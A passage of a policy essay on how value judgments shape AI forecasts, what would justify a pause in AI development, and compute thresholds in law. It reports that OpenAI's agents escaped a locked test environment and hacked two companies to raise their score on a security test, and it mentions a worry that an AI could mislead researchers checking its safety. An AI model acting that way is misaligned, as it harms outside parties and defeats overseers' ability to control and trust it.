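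The choice of average can also change a recommendation. When Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers about existential risk, the median answer was 5% or 10%, depending on the question, and the mean was above 10%, as Jones notes. The gap can be much bigger. If nine forecasters put a risk at 1% and a tenth puts it at 91%, the median is 1% and the mean is 10%, and a policy that is justified at 10% may not be at 1%. The median describes a typical member of the panel, while the mean suits an official who trusts all ten equally and wants to maximise expected value. Forecasters can check which summary was more accurate for past events but not for extinction, though they can still publish all ten answers.

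### Values after the forecast

Jones's *The A.I. Dilemma* shows how much the value premise alone can change a policy. In its model, a single planner weighs faster growth against a yearly risk of extinction and chooses the number of years, *T*, to run the AI. If consumption grows at a rate *g* and the yearly risk is δ, then after *T* years consumption has grown by a factor of e^(*gT*), and the chance that humanity has survived is e^(−δ*T*). The planner picks the *T* that maximizes this chance times the value of living at the new level of consumption, counting death as zero.

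The best time to stop is when *v* = *g*/δ, where *g* is the growth rate, δ is the risk, and *v* is the value of a year of life divided by annual consumption. For the average American today, *v* is about 6, since a year of life is worth about $250,000 and annual consumption is about $40,000. With growth of 10% and a risk of 1%, *v* would have to rise to 10.

How long that takes depends on how quickly the value of extra consumption falls as consumption grows. Economists measure this with the coefficient of relative risk aversion, γ (gamma). When consumption doubles, an extra dollar is worth half as much if γ is 1, a quarter as much if γ is 2, and an eighth as much if γ is 3. Let *c* be consumption as a multiple of today's level.

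- If γ is 1, *v* = 6 + ln *c*. It reaches 10 when ln *c* is 4, so consumption has to rise 55-fold, which takes 40 years.
- If γ is 2, *v* = 7*c* − 1. It reaches 10 after a rise of 57%, which takes four and a half years.
- If γ is 3, *v* = 6.5*c*² − 0.5. It reaches 10 after a rise of 27%, which takes a little over two years.

In Jones's second model, the planner decides once whether to adopt the AI, and all the risk comes at that moment. If humanity survives, growth rises from 2% to 10% a year. In one version the AI also halves the death rate, so people live 200 years on average instead of 100. The table gives the total extinction risk the planner accepts in the first model and the highest risk worth taking in the second.

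| γ | First model, yearly risk of 1% | Second model, faster growth only | Second model, faster growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (1.01 in the second model) | 33% | 35% | 57% |
| 2 | 4% | 4.9% | 29% |
| 3 | 2% | 1.9% | 26.5% |

Within each column, the forecast stays the same and only γ changes. When growth is the AI's only benefit, this change lowers the acceptable risk from about a third to about a fiftieth.

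Economists can learn something about γ from how people behave, and much of the literature uses values above 1. But using γ to decide how much risk everyone should take is a value judgment, and Jones partly treats it as one. With a γ of 1 or less, a planner offered infinite consumption would accept any risk short of certain extinction, a result that Jones calls "unappealing". In slides from a later talk, Jones (2025) wondered whether entrepreneurs are not very risk averse. If so, the people building AI may accept risks that most of the public would refuse, even if both groups agree on the facts.

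In the first model, the value of γ stops affecting the decision once the yearly risk passes about 1.7%, where *g*/δ falls to 6. A yearly risk of 2% therefore rules out the AI for every γ in the table.

**Delayed medicines.** The last column is much higher because extra years of life don't lose value the way extra consumer goods do. The assumption that AI would halve the death rate is an impact premise. Jones's way of counting the benefit is a value premise, since the model treats the death of 10% of the population as equal to a 10% chance that everyone dies. Each person's chance of dying is the same in both cases, but Jones acknowledges that many people consider extinction worse.

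Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, goes further by counting only the interests of people now alive, about 62 million of whom die each year. Bostrom assumes that people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence and would have about 1,400 if it ended ageing. Launching it then raises life expectancy if the risk of extinction is below 97%, because 1,400 times the chance of survival is more than 40. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%, so the 97% figure depends heavily on the medical forecast.

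**Future people.** The result also depends heavily on leaving out everyone not yet born. Bostrom showed in a 2003 paper that if possible future people count too, even very long delays can be worthwhile when they lower existential risk. In an online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a critic expected people to quote the result as a general case for speed. The reply was that concern for existing people could be one component of a more plausible view. Another comment pointed out that governments give little weight to people who don't exist yet, or even to foreigners. That describes what governments do, so Hume's question about how to get from "is" to "ought" applies here too.

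Caring more about the future can favour either more or less caution. In a version of Jones's second model where AI makes consumption infinite and γ is 2, giving more weight to the future lowers the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1% if AI has no medical benefits. If AI halves the death rate, the same change raises the acceptable risk from 30.4% to 91.2%, because all later generations would also live longer. These results assume that society must take the gamble now or never. If waiting made AI safer, later generations could have the longer lives at a lower risk, and Jones says it may be best to wait until the risk can't fall any further.

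**People who lose from the remedy.** A model with a single planner leaves out how gains and losses are divided among people. Jones points out that poorer people have more to gain from growth and would accept more risk for it. If AI raises everyone's consumption at the same rate, the formula for a γ of 2 implies that someone who consumes half as much as the average American would want to run the AI for about 11 years, at a total risk of 11%. Someone who consumes twice as much as the average would not want to run it at all. A strict limit on AI would then match the preferences of the rich and deny the poor growth that they consider worth the risk. A weak limit would expose the rich to a risk they would refuse, though they would also be best able to make their objections heard.

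**Liberty.** The calculations of Jones and Bostrom count only consumption and life, so the only harm they include from a ban on training large models is the loss of the growth and medicine it prevents. Someone who thinks people have a right to do research and run software would also count the violation of that right. They might also refuse to assign a value to freedom and demand a stronger justification for any restriction, which is close to Narayanan and Kapoor's position. Defenders of restrictions can appeal to liberty as well, by arguing that a company violates people's freedom when it imposes a risk of death on them without their consent.

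### Which judgments are the forecaster's to make

A forecaster can avoid calling a risk "acceptable" or a model "able", and can publish the whole distribution instead of choosing between a median and a mean. But somebody still has to pick the tasks, grade the borderline answers, choose which experts to ask and decide when the evidence is good enough to publish. Rudner thought objectivity required scientists to be precise about the value judgments they make. A forecaster can do this by redoing the analysis with the opposite choice and reporting how much the result changes. Betz concedes that scientists may lack the time or means to find every uncertainty in their work.

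The public and its representatives should decide the value of γ, how much weight to give future people, how much liberty is worth, and how to treat fairly those who lose out. Forecasters can still help by making conditional statements, which don't require them to endorse the condition. For example, they can say "if you would accept a one-in-three risk for a 55-fold rise in living standards, running the AI for 40 years is the best choice in the model."

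Officials may ignore advice that comes with too many qualifications, so forecasters may be tempted to leave them out. Betz takes this worry seriously, though its proponents have not supported it with detailed evidence. A forecaster who drops the qualifications to be heard has judged that action is worth more than accuracy, and has left the audience no way to disagree.

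## What would justify a pause in AI development?

Some forecasters go beyond conditional statements and recommend slowing AI development. Newspapers tend to report these recommendations as calls for a "pause", but campaigners have asked for things as different as research into ways of slowing down and an indefinite ban. A person can have good reason to support one of these but not the other.

### What the campaigners have asked for

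In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, published an open letter to AI laboratories. It asked them to stop training models more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months and to use the time to agree on safety rules. More than 25,000 people signed within five weeks, according to Metaculus, but no leading company stopped. In October 2025 the institute organised a stronger statement, which called for a ban on developing *superintelligence* (AI that far surpasses people at nearly all mental work) until there was strong public support and "broad scientific consensus" that developers could build it safely.

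In the next large letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of leading AI companies asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed it, and both companies endorsed it, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

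The letter appeared a week after OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a locked test environment. The agents had hacked into at least two other companies to get a higher score on a security test, Axios reported in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, accurately reported that the signatories asked for tools to slow AI down if that ever becomes necessary. ABC7 Los Angeles overstated this request in its headline, *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026).

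Kokotajlo and colleagues described *AI 2027* as a forecast and "not a recommendation". In July 2026 their group, the AI Futures Project, did recommend a slowdown in a second scenario, *AI 2040*, built around a policy called Plan A. In it, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race, open AI research to each other and the world, and let companies in many countries catch up. Superintelligence arrives in 2040. Without the deal it would have arrived in 2030, according to the announcement by Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026).

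A month later Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, listed four measures that the American government could impose on its own companies:

- A temporary pause on improving the best models. The government could enforce it by making companies spend all their computing power on serving customers.
- Quotas, such as 70% of computing power for customers and 25% for safety research whose code and results companies must publish. That would leave 5% for everything else.
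- A limit on the AI that companies may use in their own AI research, for example only models that finished training at least nine months earlier.
- A ceiling on risk, for example an existential risk of less than 1% a month, as estimated by independent assessors.

Lifland and colleagues think the risk ceiling would be ideal if a government could run it well. But it requires the kind of estimates that Narayanan and Kapoor consider too unreliable for policy. The example ceiling of 1% a month is also high, since a company that stayed at it for a year would run a total risk of about 11%. The planner in Jones's first model refuses to run the AI at all once the yearly risk passes about 1.7%.

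Nearly all these campaigners expect AI to become far more capable, and most expect it soon. The table lists what else they need to justify a pause.

| Request | Premises beyond the forecast |
|---|---|
| Tools for pacing (employees' letter) | A slowdown might become necessary. The tools would work. Building them does little harm. |
| Six-month pause (2023 letter) | Companies would stop. Half a year is long enough to make later models safer. The pause would not come too early to be useful. |
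| Pacing American companies | Slowing them lowers the risk even if others carry on. Auditors can check how companies use their computers. The government would apply the rules competently. |
| Plan A | The United States and China would sign a deal and keep it for 11 years. Each could verify that the other was complying. The delay would make superintelligence much safer and would be worth its cost. |
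| Ban until there is consensus | The ban would hold for as long as consensus takes. Avoiding the risk is worth giving up the benefits for all that time. Developers should have to prove safety. |

The employees need the fewest premises because they only have to show that a slowdown may one day be necessary. Someone who puts the chance of that at 5% can sign. Barnett (2026) similarly argues in *The Closing Window* that governments should keep the ability to impose restrictions even if they see no need for them today, since doing so is a relatively small burden now.

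Still, building the tools could do harm. They would let governments see and stop large training runs, and Bostrom lists a strong control apparatus and a drift towards totalitarianism among the ways a pause could go wrong. A government that has the tools may also be quicker to use them. Barnett and Scher (2025) reply in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* that the same abilities would help governments with terrorism and other security problems, so people who doubt the danger from AI should want them too. But if governments use the tools for several purposes, it matters a great deal who controls them, and the employees' letter doesn't address that.

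The request is so modest that the signatures don't show how many signatories want a slowdown now. In comments published with the letter, Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that people must coordinate to slow the race in order to survive, while John Schulman of Thinking Machines wrote only of a "possible need" for coordination.

Narayanan and Kapoor hold that anyone who wants to restrict freedom must justify the restriction to a sceptic. Supporters of the ban proposed in the October 2025 statement instead put the burden of proof on developers, who would first have to convince scientists and the public. Neither position follows from a forecast. Which one a person finds natural probably depends on whether they see building superintelligence as more like publishing a book or testing a bomb.

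### The risk with a pause and the risk without one

The case for a pause depends on how much it would reduce the risk of catastrophe, not only on how high that risk is. If the chance of a catastrophe were 30% whether or not anyone paused, a pause would have only downsides. If it were 2% without a pause and 1% with one, a pause could be very valuable. Forecasts used to evaluate a pause should therefore come as a pair of *conditional forecasts*, one of the risk with a pause and one of the risk without it.

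At a two-day workshop in 2023, Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute collected pairs of forecasts, one assuming a policy was adopted and one assuming it wasn't, from about 20 forecasters and specialists. One question was about a law to stop language models from calling themselves through their companies' APIs. Participants put the probability that AI programs built on such models would repeatedly improve themselves at 90% without the law and 67% with it. Only five or six people answered a typical question, and the technology has changed a lot since.

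The participants gave the law a 7% chance of passing by 2027. They estimated that passing it would lower the chance of self-improvement by 23 percentage points, so a campaign that raised the law's chances by 10 points would lower the chance of self-improvement by only 2.3 points. A policy can therefore be well worth adopting even if campaigning for it is a poor use of time.

Conditional forecasts can also mislead, because events influence which policies governments adopt. For example, the workshop put the chance that the United States would limit training compute by 2025 at 30% if a moderate AI catastrophe came first and at 10% otherwise.

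Suppose the world is equally likely to be dangerous or fairly safe. The risk of disaster is 20% in the dangerous world and 2% in the safe one, and a pause would cut the risk by a fifth in either world, to 16% or 1.6%. If governments pause in 30% of dangerous worlds and 10% of safe ones, three-quarters of the worlds with a pause are dangerous, and the average risk in them is 12.4%. Only 44% of the worlds without a pause are dangerous, and the average risk there is 9.9%. A forecaster who correctly estimated the risk if governments pause and the risk if they don't would therefore give a higher figure for a pause, even though pausing lowers the risk in both worlds.

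The error can also make a pause look more beneficial than it is. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts thought an AI catastrophe was five times as likely if progress is rapid as if it is slow, but that difference is not the benefit of slowing down. Progress might be slow because advanced AI turns out to be hard to build, in which case it would be less dangerous under any policy. To estimate the effect of a pause, a forecaster has to imagine a government imposing one in today's world, for reasons unrelated to how dangerous AI has turned out to be.

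### The same forecast, opposite advice

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that AI able to do an AI researcher's work was plausible by 2027 and that superintelligence could soon follow. *AI 2027* made a very similar forecast a year later. But Aschenbrenner wanted the American government to take charge of the work, guard its secrets and stay ahead of China, while the *AI 2027* team wants the US and China to slow down together. They disagree about several premises that a forecast of capabilities doesn't settle.

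The case for a pause depends partly on how hard it will be to control a superintelligence. Aschenbrenner thought the problem could be solved but would be dangerous to rush. The AI Futures Project doesn't expect people to keep control if the race continues, and Barnett and Scher call loss of control the default outcome.

They also disagree about the leader's margin. Aschenbrenner wanted a lead long enough for the United States to slow down at the critical moment without losing. The AI Futures Project expects the leader to have little margin and to be unwilling to use it for safety. Bostrom, who is much less pessimistic about AI, also puts the current leader's margin at a few months.

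Aschenbrenner thought the United States should offer China a deal after an American victory had become certain, whereas Plan A depends on reaching a deal while both sides still have something to lose.

The last disagreement is partly about values. Aschenbrenner feared above all that a dictatorship would get superintelligence first. The AI Futures Project fears that too, but it also expects a race to leave a tiny group, or a single person, in control of all superintelligent AI, even if the winner is American and the AI obeys.

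An earlier expected date for superintelligence strengthens the case for hurrying if the main danger is losing the race, and the case for pausing if the main danger is losing control. Better forecasts of when it will arrive therefore won't get the two sides to agree. Agreement might come from evidence that developers can reliably control strong models, or that two hostile governments can check each other's data centres.

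Barnett and Scher say a national project would have to keep its lead, keep dangerous AI away from terrorists, avoid war, avoid misaligned AI, turn its advantage in AI into a decisive one over other countries, and avoid a seizure of power at home. They rate its risks of lost control, war and harmful permanent rule as high. For an international halt, they rate the risks of lost control and war as low and the risk of harmful permanent rule as medium. These are the judgments of two people who favour a halt, and an advocate of the national project could draw up an equally demanding list for a halt. Barnett and Scher concede that a halt would be difficult to carry out, would delay the benefits of AI and is not a complete strategy.

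People who fear losing control also disagree about what to do. Mowshowitz reports in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* that Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute doubts that Plan A would work as written. Soares expects people who do safety research with AI to settle on wrong answers, and would prefer a complete shutdown. The *AI 2040* team sympathises but expects a shutdown to be unstable and hard to win support for. Others reject the impact premise. The journalist Timothy B. Lee doesn't believe that superintelligence implies near-omnipotence, and anyone who agrees has little reason to accept the burdens of Plan A, however soon superintelligence arrives.

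### Would rivals comply?

AI companies may all carry on even if they would all prefer that everyone stopped, because each would fall behind by stopping alone and would get ahead if only the others stopped. Axios therefore calls the situation a prisoner's dilemma. Companies can still stop briefly, as OpenAI did when it halted its own training after its agents' break-in. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, later said that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development".

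A law can solve this problem within one country by binding all its companies at once, but an American law can't bind China. Participants in the 2023 workshop gave only a 16% chance that the United States and China would sign a treaty by 2030 to disclose their large training runs to each other. Critics of an American pause conclude that it would give China the lead.

Lifland and colleagues reply that a pause would slow China too. Chinese companies train their models on the outputs of American ones, and may steal American algorithms and models, so weaker American AI would give them less to learn from. This argument is good while China is behind but gets weaker as China catches up, so it supports a short domestic pause better than a long one.

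*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) says its proposed agreement would give up America's lead, risk leaking secrets to inspectors, and burden industry and financial markets, but that this would be better than a race to superintelligence. Someone who shares Aschenbrenner's view of the control problem could agree that the agreement has these drawbacks and reject it. The published version (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2026) says the agreement would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today, but that the political will does not yet exist.

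Mowshowitz replies "Not with that attitude" to the objection that neither government would ever agree to a treaty, but this is a weak argument. A better reply is that the chance of a treaty can change. The workshop expected a serious incident to triple the odds of American limits on compute. But a plan to wait for a disaster works only if the disaster is small enough to survive and alarming enough to make governments act.

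### What happens during the pause?

If a pause stops only large training runs, factories keep making chips and researchers keep finding more efficient ways to train models. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At those rates, half a year of research would let a developer reach the same level with about 1.7 to 8 times less compute. When the pause ended, companies could use all the new chips and methods at once, and progress might be faster and more dangerous than if nobody had paused. Researchers call this unused potential an *overhang*.

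The usual answer to the overhang is to restrict research as well. Scher and colleagues would ban dangerous AI research, and Barnett thinks some limits on research would probably be necessary for any restraint that lasts more than a few months. This reduces the overhang, but it raises the question of liberty again, because limiting the ideas people may work on is a heavier restriction than limiting the machines companies may run.

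Lifting the pause gradually would be milder. Lifland and colleagues would measure the capabilities of new models and adjust the quotas accordingly. Their simplest option would use all computing power to serve customers. Companies would keep earning money, which lowers the cost of the pause, but they would probably spend some of it on more chips.

In the interview *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo proposes a more drastic safeguard for Plan A, which is to make progress reversible. If the deal broke down, the chips added since it began would be put out of use, for example by kill switches that each government held for the other's chips. This would remove the reward for breaking the deal, but only if both governments trusted the switches and neither used them by mistake or in an unrelated dispute.

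### Would the time make AI safer?

The time gained by a pause only helps if safety researchers use it well. Bostrom expects safety research to progress at a moderate rate until human-level AI exists, because researchers can't yet study the system that matters. He expects progress to then be very fast for some weeks or months, fast for about another year, and ever slower after that. Bostrom has no data for these phases, but if they are roughly right, a month's pause would help much more just after the system exists than years before.

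On this view, the 2023 letter called for a pause too early. An early pause can also do harm, because people who see no benefit from it may be less willing to pause again. Supporters of an early pause could answer that nobody can be sure of noticing the right moment, and that a company with a lead of a few months is unlikely to stop then unless rules are already in place. That is a strong reason to prepare for a pause in advance, but not to start one early.

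Soares's objection challenges Bostrom's assumption more directly. If researchers rely on the new AI to help check whether it is safe, and it misleads them, the burst of progress could be an illusion. Tests give only partial protection, because the ones in Bostrom's model can distinguish a terrible system from one that isn't obviously terrible, but not a 10% risk from a 20% risk. Even so, with tests the best plan is to launch if the system keeps passing and wait if it keeps failing, rather than to set a fixed date. This plan works only if the people in charge are willing to wait.

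Companies might also use a pause for something other than safety, so Lifland and colleagues propose a quota for safety research. Because auditors would find it hard to tell safety work from work that makes models more capable, companies would have to publish nearly everything they do under the quota. They would then have little reason to use that work to get ahead of rivals, who could read the results.

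### Can an agreement stay enforceable?

Most proposals for an international agreement would control AI through its chips. Training a leading model takes tens of thousands of chips, while running one takes only a few, so inspectors can monitor training much more easily than use. Today a few companies make nearly all advanced AI chips, which also makes the chips easier to control.

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, divide enforcement into supervising the chips inspectors know about, making sure new chips go only to supervised places, and finding undeclared chips. They conclude that as training a dangerous model takes less compute, finding undeclared chips becomes infeasible first, while the other two tasks remain feasible. They considered only technical feasibility, not law, commerce or national sovereignty, so their assessment may be too optimistic.

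Any fixed limit on compute would also go out of date. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah et al., 2025) suggests that experts revise it regularly, based on how well models perform for the compute they use. Lowering the limit keeps up with the technology but covers more people and machines, so an agreement that begins by supervising a few giant companies may end up supervising universities and ordinary businesses.

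Barnett sorts the ways governments could lose control by whether they could regain it. States that refuse inspections can later accept them, and governments can limit companies' political influence. But nobody can undo the discovery of a more efficient training method, and a dangerous model is almost impossible to recall once released. Barnett concludes that governments should act early, since they may not know when it has become too late to regain control.

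Bostrom worries that a temporary pause could become a permanent ban, and that the world would never get the benefits of AI. It is hard to fully accept both this worry and the warning that an agreement would become unenforceable within a decade or two. Tight controls on research could make an agreement last, and Bostrom's worry would then be the more serious one. Without them, a pause would end whether or not anyone wanted it to, and its value would depend on what people did with the time.

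### The cost of delay

Bostrom compares developing superintelligence to a risky operation on a patient whose illness is otherwise fatal. The patient could wait for a better surgeon but might die first. About 31 million people now die every six months. A six-month pause could cause at most that many deaths, and only if superintelligence would otherwise have ended all deaths immediately.

How long it is worth waiting depends on how fast the risk falls. Bostrom turns the life expectancies of 40 and 1,400 years into a yearly chance of death of *m*₀ = 1/40 before a successful launch and *m*₁ = 1/1,400 after it. The risk of extinction at launch begins at *p* and falls at a continuous rate *r*. Life expectancy is then highest if people wait for

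*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

years, or launch at once if this comes out negative. Suppose the risk is 20% and falls by a tenth each year. A year's wait lowers it by about 2 percentage points. In the same year 2.5% of people die, but a fifth of them would have died in the catastrophe anyway, so the real loss is also about 2%. The two nearly balance, and the best wait is about eight months. The table shows what the formula gives for other cases.

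| Initial risk | Risk falls 1% a year | Falls 10% a year | Falls 50% a year | Falls 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Launch now | Launch now | 0.6 years | 0.7 years |
| 20% | Launch now | 0.7 years | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | Launch now | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |

Long waits make sense only if the risk is high and safety research is neither hopeless nor very quick. In the bottom left cell, the formula's best option is to launch at once despite a 50% chance of killing everybody, because its value premise counts only the average number of years people have left to live.

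Few people would choose like that, and Bostrom adds models in which extra years lose some of their value as life gets longer, and these favour somewhat longer waits. Changing one assumption in the eight-month case also lengthens the best wait, to about two and a half years if people value each future year 3% less than the one before, or to almost 11 years if superintelligence adds only 20 years of life. So someone who doubts that AI would soon cure ageing can use Bostrom's formula to defend a long pause.

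The old, the sick and the poor also have less to lose from an early launch than the young and healthy, who can more safely wait. Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to the worst off would shorten the best timetable. But people don't care only about their own survival. Bostrom's model would favour an early launch for Olle Häggström, a 58-year-old mathematician, yet in *Full speed ahead* Häggström calls this kind of advocacy for speed "abhorrent". Bostrom accepts that people may care about their grandchildren or future generations.

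Bostrom says that the analysis does not by itself support any policy, and summarizes its practical implication as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He means that developers should reach human-level AI quickly and then be ready to pause for some months or a few years before using it at full scale. If their leads are still only a few months, hardly any of them could pause that long alone without losing its lead. Even someone who accepts Bostrom's case for speed would then have a reason to want the tools that the 1,171 employees asked for to be ready before human-level AI exists.

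## What would justify a compute threshold?

A government that wants to monitor AI development, or to have the power to pause it, has to decide which models its rules cover. Officials can't examine every model that companies and universities produce, so most lawmakers have sorted models by the amount of computation used to train them. A *compute threshold* is an amount of training computation above which legal duties or prohibitions apply to a model. It is measured in *FLOPs*, or floating-point operations, each of which is one arithmetic step such as a multiplication.

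Ten thousand of Nvidia's H100 chips, running at 40% of their top speed, would take about a month to perform 10^25 FLOP and about ten months to perform 10^26. OpenAI trained GPT-3 in 2020 with roughly 3 × 10^23 FLOP, and outside estimates for GPT-4, released in 2023, are around 2 × 10^25.

Every compute threshold relies on the claim that more training compute tends to produce a more capable model. That claim was reasonable when lawmakers adopted it. At the time, most training compute went to *pre-training*, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Its share was 90% to 99%, according to a 2025 essay by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, and writers from Google DeepMind. More pre-training compute meant a larger model, more data and, fairly reliably, stronger abilities.

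### How 10^25 and 10^26 became law

The European Union's AI Act (2024) presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and guard against theft. These duties have applied since August 2025. A developer may argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite exceeding the threshold, and the Commission may classify a model below it as risky on other evidence.

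In the United States, President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set the threshold ten times higher, at 10^26, and mainly asked developers to report to the government. It set a threshold of 10^23 for models trained mostly on biological sequences such as DNA. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Since then, federal policy has focused on winning the AI race against China and removing regulation, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think-tank study, while the states have kept passing their own laws.

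California's SB 53 adopted the 10^26 figure. The California Department of Technology's published definition also counts compute used to adjust a model after its first training run. Developers above the threshold must publish a short safety report. Those that also have annual revenue above $500 million must publish and carry out a plan for managing catastrophic risks, meaning risks that could kill more than 50 people or do $1 billion of damage, according to a California Assembly committee in September 2025. In an Assembly analysis from two months earlier, the revenue limit was $100 million, and its stated purpose was to spare smaller startups.

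New York and Illinois have since enacted laws of the same type, built on transparency, safety plans and incident reports, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The bill that New York's legislature first passed, in June 2025, combined a threshold of 10^26 FLOP with a training cost above $100 million. It also covered cheaper models trained to imitate a covered model. The state later brought its law closer to California's.

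### From a trend to a number

Scaling laws describe a smooth curve, with no point at which danger begins. Justifying a compute threshold therefore requires a premise about impact, for example that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP could help a beginner make a virus. Factors besides size also matter a lot, as in Biden's executive order on AI, which set its threshold for biological models a thousand times lower than its general one.

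There is little direct evidence about how much training compute makes a model dangerous. In the Active Site trial, AI models from mid-2025 gave laboratory novices no significant help, though the leading models of that time had probably all passed the EU's compute threshold. One small trial of one kind of harm doesn't prove that the threshold is too low. But it does mean that nobody set the threshold by first finding dangerous models and then measuring the compute used to train them. Many economists similarly treated government debt of 90% of national income as a danger line.

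Proposals for international bans show that people who accept the same trend can still set very different limits. Koopmanschap and Barten collected the limits from four of them: the agreements drafted by Scher and colleagues and by Al Ramiah and colleagues, Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*, and *A Narrow Path* by Andrea Miotti and colleagues.

| Proposal | Ban on training above | Licensing or monitoring above |
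|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | None given |
| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP |

All four proposals are meant to prevent a catastrophe from advanced AI, and the strictest ban starts at a thousandth of the compute of the laxest. Under two of them a developer could train a new GPT-4 with a licence, and under the other two it would be illegal. No further research on scaling would settle which is right, because the disagreement is partly about which mistake is worse. A low limit leaves a margin in case someone discovers a more efficient way to train dangerous models, but it also bans many harmless and useful ones. A high limit does the opposite. (A limit of 10^24 would also be harder to enforce, since a thousand chips could reach it in about a month.)

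### A filter needs less evidence than a ban

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler made the best-known case for thresholds in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). They argue that compute is currently the most suitable measure for finding the models that deserve a closer look, because it correlates with capability and risk, developers can estimate it before training, and outsiders can check it. They want a threshold to be a first filter that triggers notification and testing. They do not claim that compute measures danger well, and they say regulators should not decide on stricter measures from compute alone.

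How sure an official needs to be before setting a compute threshold depends on what crossing it triggers. Suppose, for illustration, that a dangerous model would do $10 billion of harm and that the government decides only by comparing expected costs and benefits.

| Duty | Cost per model | Share of the harm it prevents | Chance of danger at which it pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notify the government | $100,000 | 10% | 1 in 10,000 |
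| Undergo independent tests | $10 million | 50% | 1 in 500 |
| Don't train the model | $1 billion in lost benefits | 100% | 1 in 10 |

A large training run may be enough reason to think that a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being dangerous, but an estimate of 1 in 10 would take test results or some other knowledge of what the model can do. The chance needed to justify a ban also depends on how bad the harm would be. If the harm were a hundred times greater, a ban would be justified at a chance of 1 in 1,000 rather than 1 in 10, so people who expect extinction can defend a ban on evidence that others find weak. Anyone who objects to the loss of liberty would require a higher chance for each policy, especially for a ban.

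Sara Hooker, who then led the research lab of the AI company Cohere, argued against thresholds in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). Hooker concludes that the thresholds in force are shortsighted and will probably fail to reduce risk, because the relation between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, small models have overtaken much larger ones from a year or so before, and researchers are bad at predicting which abilities appear at which size. If governments use thresholds at all, Hooker recommends that they adjust the numbers as the technology changes and combine compute with other measures of risk.

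Heim and Koessler, who defend thresholds, agree with Hooker that compute is an imperfect proxy, and they want regulators to update the threshold. They disagree with Hooker about how useful a filter is when it lets some dangerous models through, which depends on what officials are looking for. The newest abilities will probably keep appearing first in models with very large training budgets, as Epoch AI also expects, so a compute filter should catch the first model that can do something unprecedented. It is much worse at catching later models with the same ability, which may be small and cheap to train.

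The alternatives to a compute threshold also have drawbacks. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which the governor commissioned, recommended that regulators consider risk evaluations and a model's "downstream footprint" as well as its size, according to eWeek's *California Needs AI Law to Protect from 'Irreversible Harms'*. But nobody can evaluate a model before it exists, and its footprint takes time to grow. A Michigan bill uses spending instead of compute, covering anyone who has spent at least $100 million in a year and $5 million on a single model, according to the Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow*. Spending is easy to measure, but it is an even weaker indicator of danger than compute.

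The White House's voluntary framework reportedly covers closed models that are "state-of-the-art" and a national security risk. A person familiar with the briefing told Fortune (2026) that neither term had a clear definition, and smaller laboratories worry that a few dominant firms are shaping the rules. These criteria are closer to what officials care about than a FLOP count is, but a developer can't tell from them whether it is covered.

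California's SB 53 requires the Department of Technology to review the law's definitions every year and to prefer ones that are simple, that developers can apply before training begins, and that outsiders can verify. These criteria are close to the advantages Heim and Koessler list. They all make a law easier to administer, but a threshold could meet every one of them and still be set at the wrong level.

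### Why compute has become a weaker guide

Epoch AI's essay gives three reasons why compute has become a worse proxy for capability since the EU drafted its law. Developers now get large gains from kinds of training that use little compute, they use compute in ways most laws don't count, and much of what a model can do depends on the tools its users give it.

The clearest example is OpenAI's o1, a model that learned to reason at length before answering. Epoch AI's best guess is that OpenAI built it from the earlier GPT-4o, using extra training that took less than 10% of the compute of GPT-4o's pre-training. On a set of difficult science questions, the score rose from 48% to 77%, and on hard mathematics problems from 50% to 95%. Had OpenAI spent the same compute on more pre-training, Epoch AI thinks the scores would barely have changed. (Part of the gain came from letting o1 think for longer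 on each question, which doesn't count as training at all.)

A compute threshold doesn't capture a change like this. If a model trained with 9 × 10^25 FLOP gets another 10%, its total rises to 9.9 × 10^25, still below California's threshold, although it might now solve nearly twice as many hard problems. Training of this kind was growing about tenfold every three to five months when Epoch AI wrote, against four- to fivefold a year for pre-training. As it grows, it will make up more of the total, but the total will still count a FLOP of either kind equally. Scher and colleagues anticipate the problem in one of the proposals in Koopmanschap and Barten's table, which would set a separate, tenfold lower limit of 10^23 FLOP for training that modifies an existing model.

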